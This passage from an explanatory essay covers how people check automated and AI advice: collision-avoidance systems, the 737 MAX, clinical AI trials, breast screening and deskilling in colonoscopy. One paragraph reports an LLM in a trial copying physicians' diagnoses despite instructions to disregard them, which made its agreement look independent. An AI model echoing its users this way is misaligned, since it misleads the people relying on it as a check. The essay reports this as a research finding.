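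Measuring a pilot's response too early can make a correct response look wrong. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when its crew receives an advisory to climb at that rate. A pilot who responds after five seconds, at the standard acceleration, will still be descending slightly at eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that gives credit for the best climb rate the aircraft could have reached by then. Even with that allowance, they found that pilots had not followed a substantial number of advisories correctly.

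Pilots report better compliance than the radar study found. EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports that pilots did not follow 15% of advisories, 45% of those because they had seen the other aircraft. The survey relies on memory, and a pilot who responded weakly or late may count that as following the advisory. The radar study did not investigate reasons, so it does not show how many pilots decided to override an advisory and how many were startled or slow.

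The harm caused by the poor responses is also hard to measure. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed further apart vertically when pilots followed advisories correctly. But FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL acknowledged dangerous cases were too rare for statistically significant conclusions.

Manufacturers can remove much of the problem by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus offers this on its aircraft and cites the poor compliance figures as a reason to use it.

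### ACAS X: advice computed in advance

TCAS is difficult to improve because changing one of its many rules can affect the others unexpectedly. It also gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers that engineers compute before the aircraft flies. Regulators in the United States and Europe have approved ACAS X for commercial airspace.

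Katz and colleagues describe the calculation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to plan a series of decisions when their results are uncertain. It has four parts:

- **States** describe the encounter. For vertical advisories they are the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely apart horizontally.
- **Actions** are the possible advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) counts 16, plus "clear of conflict".
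- **Probabilities** describe what may happen next, including unexpected manoeuvres by the other aircraft and delays by the pilot.
- **Costs** are very high for a collision and much lower for giving an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it.

A simplified example shows how the table is produced. Suppose the two aircraft can be at the same height, one level apart or two levels apart, and they collide if they are at the same height when time runs out. Without an advisory, there is an 80% chance that their separation stays the same, a 10% chance that the other aircraft moves up one level and a 10% chance that it moves down one. With an advisory, the pilot moves one level further away 90% of the time and otherwise responds too late to change anything. The penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for each advisory.

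The calculation, called dynamic programming, starts at the end. With one step left and both aircraft at the same height, waiting has an average penalty of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 points. An advisory has an average penalty of 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101, so it is the better choice. With two steps left, the program uses these results instead of following every possible future. An advisory at the same height then adds 1 point and leads to a 90% chance of being one level apart with one step left, where the lowest average penalty is 1, and a 10% chance of still being at the same height, where it is 101. The average total is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 101 = 12.

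| Height difference | One step left: wait | One step left: advise | Two steps left: wait | Two steps left: advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same height | 800 | **101** | 81 | **12** |
| One level | 100 | **1** | 10.9 | **1.1** |
| Two levels | **0** | 1 | **0.1** | 1 |

The better choice is in bold. With two steps left and two levels between the aircraft, a collision is possible, but waiting is better because there will still be time to act if the gap narrows. ACAS X avoids many unnecessary alerts by waiting in such cases.

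The penalties are human judgements. If the penalty for an advisory were 200 points instead of 1, the table would recommend waiting when the aircraft were one level apart with one step left, despite a 10% chance of collision. The table also depends on engineers' assumptions about pilots. If pilots responded in time in only half of cases, the expected penalty for an advisory at the same height with one step left would be 501 points instead of 101.

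In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state, allows for sensor errors by averaging over several likely states, and picks the action with the best value in its table. The pilot sees only the resulting instruction. The table has far too many entries for anyone to read through, and an engineer who looks up an entry will find only a number, with no reason given for it.

### Where the trust comes from

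The pilot can't check the advice, so other people have to check it beforehand. Engineers used nine months of radar tracks from across much of the United States to build a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other. They use the model to generate artificial encounters and count near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Estimating a probability of one in a billion would take billions of ordinary simulations, so they generate dangerous encounters more often than they would normally occur and correct for this afterwards.

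Another method, described in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways for the system to fail. Engineers also flew 279 scripted encounters while developing the airliner version, ACAS Xa. Airline pilots then flew with it for nine months. Systems in service broadcast every resolution advisory they give, so researchers can look for problems.

The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it. The ratio includes collisions the system causes as well as those it fails to prevent. EUROCONTROL reports that in a European simulation study, the ratio was 4.9% for TCAS and between 3.7% and 4.2% for ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa also reduced advisories from 1,624 to 638 in 12 million simulated flight hours. These figures come from models, not real collisions, and ACAS Xa did slightly worse than TCAS in a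 few kinds of encounter.

Both systems also withhold resolution advisories near the ground, where a descent could be fatal. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided at low altitude over the Potomac River in Washington. According to FlightGlobal, an FAA official testified that neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa, as designed, would have given more than a traffic alert. In a simulation, a prototype for helicopters gave the army crew a traffic alert 73 seconds before the collision.

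### When following advice almost automatically is defensible

Requiring pilots to follow TCAS before they can check its advice is defensible because TCAS does one narrow task. It works from a few measured quantities and usually chooses only whether an aircraft should climb or descend, and how fast. Engineers can therefore simulate a representative range of encounters, which nobody could do for every question a clinician might type into an LLM. A shortage of time alone wouldn't justify the requirement, since hurried people can follow bad advice as easily as good.

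The collision-avoidance system's reliability has been measured repeatedly, including the harm it causes. A pilot with a few seconds and an imprecise traffic display is unlikely to do better. The system also coordinates two crews, so if one overrides it, the other's correct response can become dangerous. Few medical recommendations work like that, because a doctor who rejects a drug suggestion doesn't usually make another doctor's good decision a bad one.

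The exceptions have to be clear before an emergency, because a pilot has no time during one to work out when her own judgement should prevail. She also needs regular simulator training to make the response a habit, because real advisories are rare. The European radar data contain about one initial advisory per 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might see one every nine years, which is too rare to cause alert fatigue.

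### Sepsis alerts and stroke triage

A sepsis alert is a poor candidate for binding advice. In the Michigan validation of Epic's first model, a rule requiring antibiotics after every alert would have applied to 6,128 hospital stays without sepsis and would not have helped patients whose sepsis the model missed. Treatment also depends on the patient, since intravenous fluids that help one person with sepsis can harm another who also has heart failure.

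Clinicians also usually have more time than pilots. International sepsis guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour when a patient is in shock or very likely to have sepsis, but allow up to three hours for a rapid investigation when sepsis is only possible and there is no shock. A clinician in a hurry can still examine the patient, even if the FDA is right that she can't review how the software reached its result.

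A hospital could require a smaller step, such as having a nurse see every flagged patient within 15 minutes. At Michigan's accuracy, nurses would make about eight visits for each sepsis case found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on staffing, but a needless visit does much less harm than a needless course of treatment.

Stroke triage comes closer to meeting the conditions. Some software checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts the specialists who can remove the clot. The task is narrow, a specialist can confirm the result by looking at the scan, and delay destroys brain tissue. In a 2023 randomised trial at four Houston-area hospitals, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues found that such software shortened the time from arrival to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes.

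A hospital could reasonably require the stroke team to open the scan and begin to assemble as soon as an alert arrives, with an exception for, say, a patient who has refused treatment. A specialist who has seen the scan should still decide whether to thread a catheter into the patient's brain. The hospital should also make sure that radiologists don't postpone scans the software hasn't flagged, because the software will miss some blockages.

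### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved the opposite arrangement, in which software acted on its own and its designers relied on pilots to correct it within seconds if it went wrong. The software, MCAS, was conventional automation, not AI. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, but it used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

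On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within about four seconds. Partly for that reason, Boeing classified the failure in normal flight as "major", which requires less evidence than "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the movement alone, without simulating the sensor fault that caused it. In the real flights, that fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator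 and considered the result catastrophic.

Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, to act only once per event, and never to push the nose down harder than a pilot could counter by pulling back on the column. These changes made safety depend less on how fast pilots recognise the fault.

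TCAS also assumes that pilots respond within five seconds, and the radar study suggests that many don't. But researchers have measured the shortfall, and the designers of ACAS X allowed for a range of delays instead. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, ACAS Xa's safety advantage over TCAS was largest, at about 47%, when one pilot did not follow the advisory. A hospital that counts on doctors to notice a bad recommendation in time should likewise measure how long they take amid the usual alarms and interruptions.

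## Arranging the work so that errors are caught

A hospital can train its doctors to catch bad AI recommendations, but the physicians in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs and still scored lower when the AI's advice contained planted errors. The hospital can also change when doctors see the AI's answer, what appears beside it, how long they wait for it, and whether a colleague reviews the case too. Researchers have tested most of these arrangements, though seldom with real patients.

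### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis first may look mainly for findings that fit it, an effect called anchoring. If she writes down her own diagnosis first, she can compare the AI's advice with it, but she may then defend her own answer. In Küper's study, dermatologists who gave their own diagnosis first switched to the AI's answer in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right.

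*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting an AI before and after physicians wrote their own answers. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case and read the program's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. In the AI-second group, they answered with the help of ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted in the case and their answers together. The program gave its own analysis, then a table of agreements and disagreements, with comments on each diagnosis. The physicians then kept or revised their answers.

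The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%. The adjusted difference of 3.0 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

Both groups scored higher than the 75% that physicians scored without AI. That baseline came from the AI-second group's first answers, so some of that group's gain may come from attempting the case a second time. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the group's cases after the physicians consulted the AI, and fell in 12.

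The trial can't show which order catches more errors, because the researchers didn't plant any. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so physicians could raise their scores by following it closely. A doctor who sees the advice first might do better on average and still be easier to mislead in the few cases where it is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that the program anchored on the physicians' answers. Across 58 cases, all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it had already received the physician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. A physician may find such agreement reassuring even though the program has partly copied her. Developers could avoid this by giving the model only the case, storing its answer, and showing it to the physician after she has committed to hers. The trial didn't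 test this fix.

Committing to a diagnosis first also leaves a record of what the doctor thought before she saw the AI's advice. Once the hospital learns the right diagnosis, it can use that record to count how many decisions the AI changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The extra time seems modest. The AI-second group took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that may have been due to chance, or 92 seconds longer after the researchers removed six participants who hadn't followed the procedure.

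### Cues about which advice to doubt

A designer can also mark the advice that deserves suspicion without changing the order. Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 72 physicians trained to use LLMs. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and the average confidence of three LLMs in each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour.

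In their trial registration, Qazi and colleagues planned to show red when the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green when all three models were 100% confident, and orange in between.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). According to a copy of the registration on the trial-tracking website Syfrah (2026), physicians could earn up to 18 points for the top diagnosis and at most one for each other correct answer, so the score mainly reflects whether they got the diagnosis right. If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points. Physicians saw both cues together, so the result can't show how much each contributed. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so physicians couldn't use it to work out which recommendation to doubt. The trial is reported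 in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

The traffic light is only useful if the rating models detect the adviser's mistakes. The registration lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the last of which also wrote the advice. The trial was an easy test of detection because the researchers inserted the errors, and a model can readily flag a mistake it wouldn't have made. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may well miss it, and so may the other two, since developers train LLMs on much of the same text.

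An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the adviser gives 100 wrong recommendations, and a physician without cues corrects 30 of them. With cues, she corrects 70% of the errors marked with a red light but only 20% of the others, because seeing no red light reassures her. The raters flag none of the errors they share with the adviser, but 80% of the rest.

| Errors the raters share | Errors with a red light | Errors she corrects |
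|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 40 | 48 | 44 |
| 80 | 16 | 28 |

If the raters shared 80 of the errors, she would do slightly better without the light. A hospital that wants to use such a cue should therefore test the raters on mistakes the adviser has actually made.

### Making people stop and think

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist, a pause, or a request to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, and its suggestions were wrong for a quarter of the meals.

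Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to click to see it, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. Participants did about equally well in all three forcing versions, so the researchers pooled the results. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

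| | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, forcing more than tripled the success rate, but people with no AI still did far better. Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference. Judging by the figures, it lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. If those rates held with a better AI, forcing would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. It could still be worthwhile where following a wrong suggestion is much more dangerous than rejecting a right one.

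The participants were choosing food, so the percentages are weak evidence about doctors, who may have more relevant knowledge to draw on during a pause. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex, a complaint that is probably familiar to people who install hospital software. Those who trusted or liked a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that picks the version its staff prefer may catch fewer errors.

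Forcing also helped participants who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped the rest. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. The other participants' share rose from 3% to 6%, which may have been due to chance.

A 30-second wait before each of 60 recommendations would take half an hour out of a clinician's day, and she could spend the waits reading her messages instead of checking the recommendations. It makes more sense to interrupt her only for serious concerns, as Penda's program does with its red alerts.

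### Withholding weak advice

Another option is selective prediction, described earlier, which leaves doubtful advice off the screen. Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads a medical AI laboratory at Harvard Medical School, favours a version of this. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports his team's study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI did better than most of them, but using it did not improve their average accuracy, which Rajpurkar attributes to their putting too little weight on its advice. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while unconfident advice made the radiologists perform worse. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

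The earlier formula shows where to set the threshold. If the system displays a recommendation that has probability a of being right, the final decision is right with probability a·h1 + (1 − a)·h0. Let u be the probability that the clinician is right when the system shows nothing. On accuracy alone, it should stay silent if

a < (u − h0)/(h1 − h0)

Suppose a professional is right 70% of the time with no advice, 95% with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice. Advice then improves her accuracy on average only if its chance of being correct is above (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or about 67%. The system should hide advice below that threshold.

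u has to be measured in clinicians who know that the system has withheld advice. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who were told that the model was deferring to them had a rate of correct treatment decisions 7 percentage points lower than clinicians with no AI. If the message lowered accuracy by the same amount here, u would fall to 63% and the threshold to about 57%. The system should then show some fairly doubtful advice, because she would make more errors if it were withheld.

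A hospital also has to decide what happens to the patient after the software withholds its advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want the rules for this set beforehand, including when to escalate a case. They list the rate of withheld advice among the figures to monitor. A sudden rise could mean that the patients or the data have changed.

### Using the AI to decide who gets two readers

In the arrangements described so far, the AI either advises on every case or gives no advice. It can also determine how much human attention each case receives, as in the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. The trial provides the strongest evidence for any arrangement in this section, because researchers randomised real patients and followed them for years.

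In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial's AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screen.

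| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a fall. It does make a large increase unlikely. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did.

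Some of the extra cancers may never have harmed anyone. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high grade, which are more likely to become dangerous. Most of the 53 extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

A single reader with AI did much better in MASAI than the earlier eye-tracking study might suggest, presumably because the AI made far fewer errors than in that study's test set. The AI group had both the risk score and the highlighting, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

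The readers' skill may also have mattered. AJMC reports that 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. A novice reading alone might rely more on the software.

Changing the software can also change which screening exams get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the program used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would roughly halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads. It would make little difference for interval cancers, because both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of them.

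### A second person

Airlines have relied on a second pilot to catch errors for decades. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring handles the radio and checklists, watches the instruments, and speaks up if the aircraft or the other pilot departs from the plan. When one of them sets a new altitude for the autopilot, the other usually confirms it aloud.

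With the diversion aid described earlier, the pilot flying could keep control while the pilot monitoring checks the recommended runway against a chart and the fuel figure against the gauges. If both pilots only read the aid's ranking, neither has checked it against another source.

Giving someone the job of challenging a colleague doesn't ensure that they do it. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 accidents in which airline crews' actions had played a part, and found that monitoring or challenging had failed in 31. The review covered only accidents, so it doesn't measure how many errors monitoring pilots catch on other flights.

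Radiology programmes differ in how independently the second reader works. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German programme, in which two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently and a consensus conference may settle difficult cases. At Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. This lets the second reader concentrate on possible disagreements, but a colleague's judgement that a mammogram is normal may influence her much as an AI's would.

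The AI can be an independent reader too. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram before seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't lead them to dismiss a cancer they would otherwise have found. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to the consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found that three readers did better than the conventional arrangement.

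But this adds discussions without reducing the number of readings. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading, but several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it. A programme in one of those countries may have to choose MASAI's arrangement and give up some independence.

### A worked protocol for one recommendation

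The clinician with the feverish child can't call a consensus conference, but her clinic could combine several of these arrangements. It could also borrow an idea from *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that tells doctors what to confirm before each treatment and what to do if the answer changes. Using it, 250 physicians wrote treatment plans that covered more of an expert panel's requirements. The study didn't test whether they noticed wrong advice.

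No trial has tested the whole protocol below.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The software checks that the child's age and data are within the program's operational domain, and otherwise gives no advice. | Judgement. Jabbour's experiment tested a different filter, which used the known diagnoses. |
| 2. The clinician records her diagnosis and planned treatment. | Mixed trial evidence. Everett's trial found no clear overall advantage for either order, and Buçinca's forcing designs, one of which used this step, helped laypeople resist wrong advice. |
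| 3. The program works from the findings alone, without her diagnosis. | Judgement, prompted by the anchoring in Everett's trial. |
| 4. The screen shows where the two plans differ and which finding would decide between them. | Partial trial evidence. Everett's program compared the answers, but the trial didn't isolate that feature. Wang's study supports naming the deciding finding only as a way to write fuller plans. |
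| 5. Other models rate the advice, and a low rating turns the light red. | Trial evidence from written cases with planted errors (Qazi). |
| 6. Conventional software blocks any dose outside the safe range for the child's weight. | Judgement. |
| 7. If the plans differ or the light is red, the clinician makes a fresh observation, such as counting breaths or running a malaria test, before she prescribes. | Trial evidence that forcing reduces over-reliance, from laypeople only. The choice of observation is judgement. |
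| 8. If doubt remains and a mistake could be serious, a colleague examines the child before hearing either diagnosis. | Judgement. The trials of extra readers concern mammograms. |
| 9. The clinic phones the family three days later and reviews a random sample of cases. | Judgement. |

Suppose in 1,000 such visits the program is right 900 times and the clinician's first diagnosis is right 800 times. They might agree on the right answer in 770 visits, agree on the same wrong answer in 40, and differ in the other 190. If step 7 takes three minutes, doing it whenever they differ would take 570 minutes, an average of about 34 seconds per visit across all 1,000. Red lights on cases where they agree would add to that time.

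The 190 disagreements contain 60 of the program's 100 errors. In the other 40, the clinician made the same mistake, so the comparison won't prompt her to look again. Step 5 might catch some of them if the rating models don't make the same mistake. Otherwise the clinic has to rely on step 9. A careful review of 100 randomly chosen visits where she and the program agreed should find about five of these shared errors.

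## Whether professionals keep the skill to check

The protocol for the feverish child works only if the clinician can still diagnose pneumonia without the program. In the example, her first diagnosis was right in 30 of the 100 visits where the program was wrong. Suppose that after several years of reading its suggestions, she is right in only 20. She would have lost a third of her ability to correct the program from her own knowledge, but the clinic would hardly notice, because the best she and the program could do together would fall only from 930 correct diagnoses per 1,000 visits to 920.

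Skills fade when people stop using them, and the more reliable a system is, the less practice people get between its failures. Casner (2014), a NASA researcher, described how, when cockpit automation reaches its limits, pilots suddenly need manual and reasoning skills they have lost through disuse.

"Deskilling" can refer to several problems. An experienced doctor may lose a skill she once had. A trainee may never acquire it, because the software did the difficult part during the years when she would have learned. A trainee may also mistake the software's errors for good practice. Most of the evidence concerns experienced doctors, and most of that comes from colonoscopy.

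### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI software in late 2021 for a randomised trial, and from then on it was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the software, 795 from the three months before it arrived and 648 from the three months after. They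 left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after it arrived, to give doctors time to adjust.

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, found the result surprising and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible (Rogelberg, 2025).

The trial randomised which of the later patients had AI, but the main comparison is between earlier and later patients, so the randomisation doesn't rule out other causes. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they couldn't adjust fully for differences in who was being examined.

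Poland also suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. The number of eligible colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. These figures may overstate the growth in the doctors' total workload, because they count only diagnostic colonoscopies and the centres had stopped doing screening ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

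Colonoscopies with the software on had a detection rate of 25.3%, also lower than before the software arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas and the software helped doctors find some they would otherwise have missed. Another is that the doctors had become less thorough and the software made up for about half of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation and suggest that AI's benefit in earlier trials may be partly due to worse performance in the comparison groups, whose doctors were also using AI on other patients.

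Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without the software, and Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when detection software was running. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to mark the screen may search less carefully when it is off.

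### Later studies

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the table can be compared only within each row.

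| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the software was gone. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from roughly a five-point fall to a two-point rise, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The software hadn't helped these doctors, and some found its sound signal disturbing, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

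The less experienced doctors benefited while the software was on. But on average they began the last phase about 17 months further into their training than the first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the problem is inattention rather than lost skill, it may end soon after doctors stop using the software. Doctors would then still have their skills, but inattention would remain a problem in hospitals that keep the software on, because doctors there have to spot what it misses.

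Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with the software in half of the examination rooms. Detection without the software did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. But the patients in the two sets of rooms may not have been comparable. Among equal numbers of matched patients, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* attributes that gap to unmeasured differences, and says that studies of deskilling vary too much in method to allow a definite conclusion.

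### Trainees

Trainees find more adenomas when they use AI software, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials. But a high detection rate with the software doesn't show what a trainee has learned. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that the software could become a crutch and hide a lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it.

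*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI detection software and three who had trained without it. All six then did 1,000 colonoscopies unaided. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because they had learned from the frequent alerts to look carefully.

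This is the opposite of what the editorial warned about, but the result comes from only six doctors. Earlier research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite found detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees. If doctors' rates have a standard deviation of even five points for reasons unrelated to training, two groups of three would differ by this much about one time in five by chance, even with 6,000 patients examined.

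There is less evidence on whether trainees learn a system's mistakes. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to classify simulated tissue samples for an invented disease, with suggestions from an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of sample. The volunteers kept making the AI's mistake after it was gone, even though the researchers had told them how to classify the samples by the proportion of cells of each colour. But the volunteers were laypeople, and a medical trainee has more to check the AI against, including textbooks, supervisors and biopsy results.

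A doctor who has learned to make the same mistakes as a program is a particularly poor check on it. In the clinic example, comparing the doctor's diagnoses with the program's exposed 60 of the program's 100 errors. If the doctor had learned from the program and shared 70 of its errors, the comparison would expose only 30. She might also feel more confident, since she and the program would agree more often.

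### Why hand-flying is the wrong comparison

Pilots have worked with automation for longer than doctors, and the best-known study of their skills separates flying by hand from thinking. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots flew with automation, then by hand, then by hand from raw instrument readings. The researchers recorded significant deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course.

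The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan their instruments well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking the automation normally did for them, such as deciding on the next navigation step or recognising a failed instrument. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

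The study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how good they had been before or how quickly they declined. Slides from NASA conclude more broadly from the study that well-learned hand-eye skills last without regular practice, but the ability to recall procedures and reason through steps does not.

Checking an AI recommendation is mostly reasoning. A pilot vetting the diversion aid's first choice has to work out roughly where the aircraft is, how much fuel it will burn and what the weather is like. Those tasks resemble the ones the pilots found difficult. Colonoscopy takes both manual and mental skill, and a doctor might still steer the instrument well after becoming worse at noticing adenomas.

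### Practising without the system

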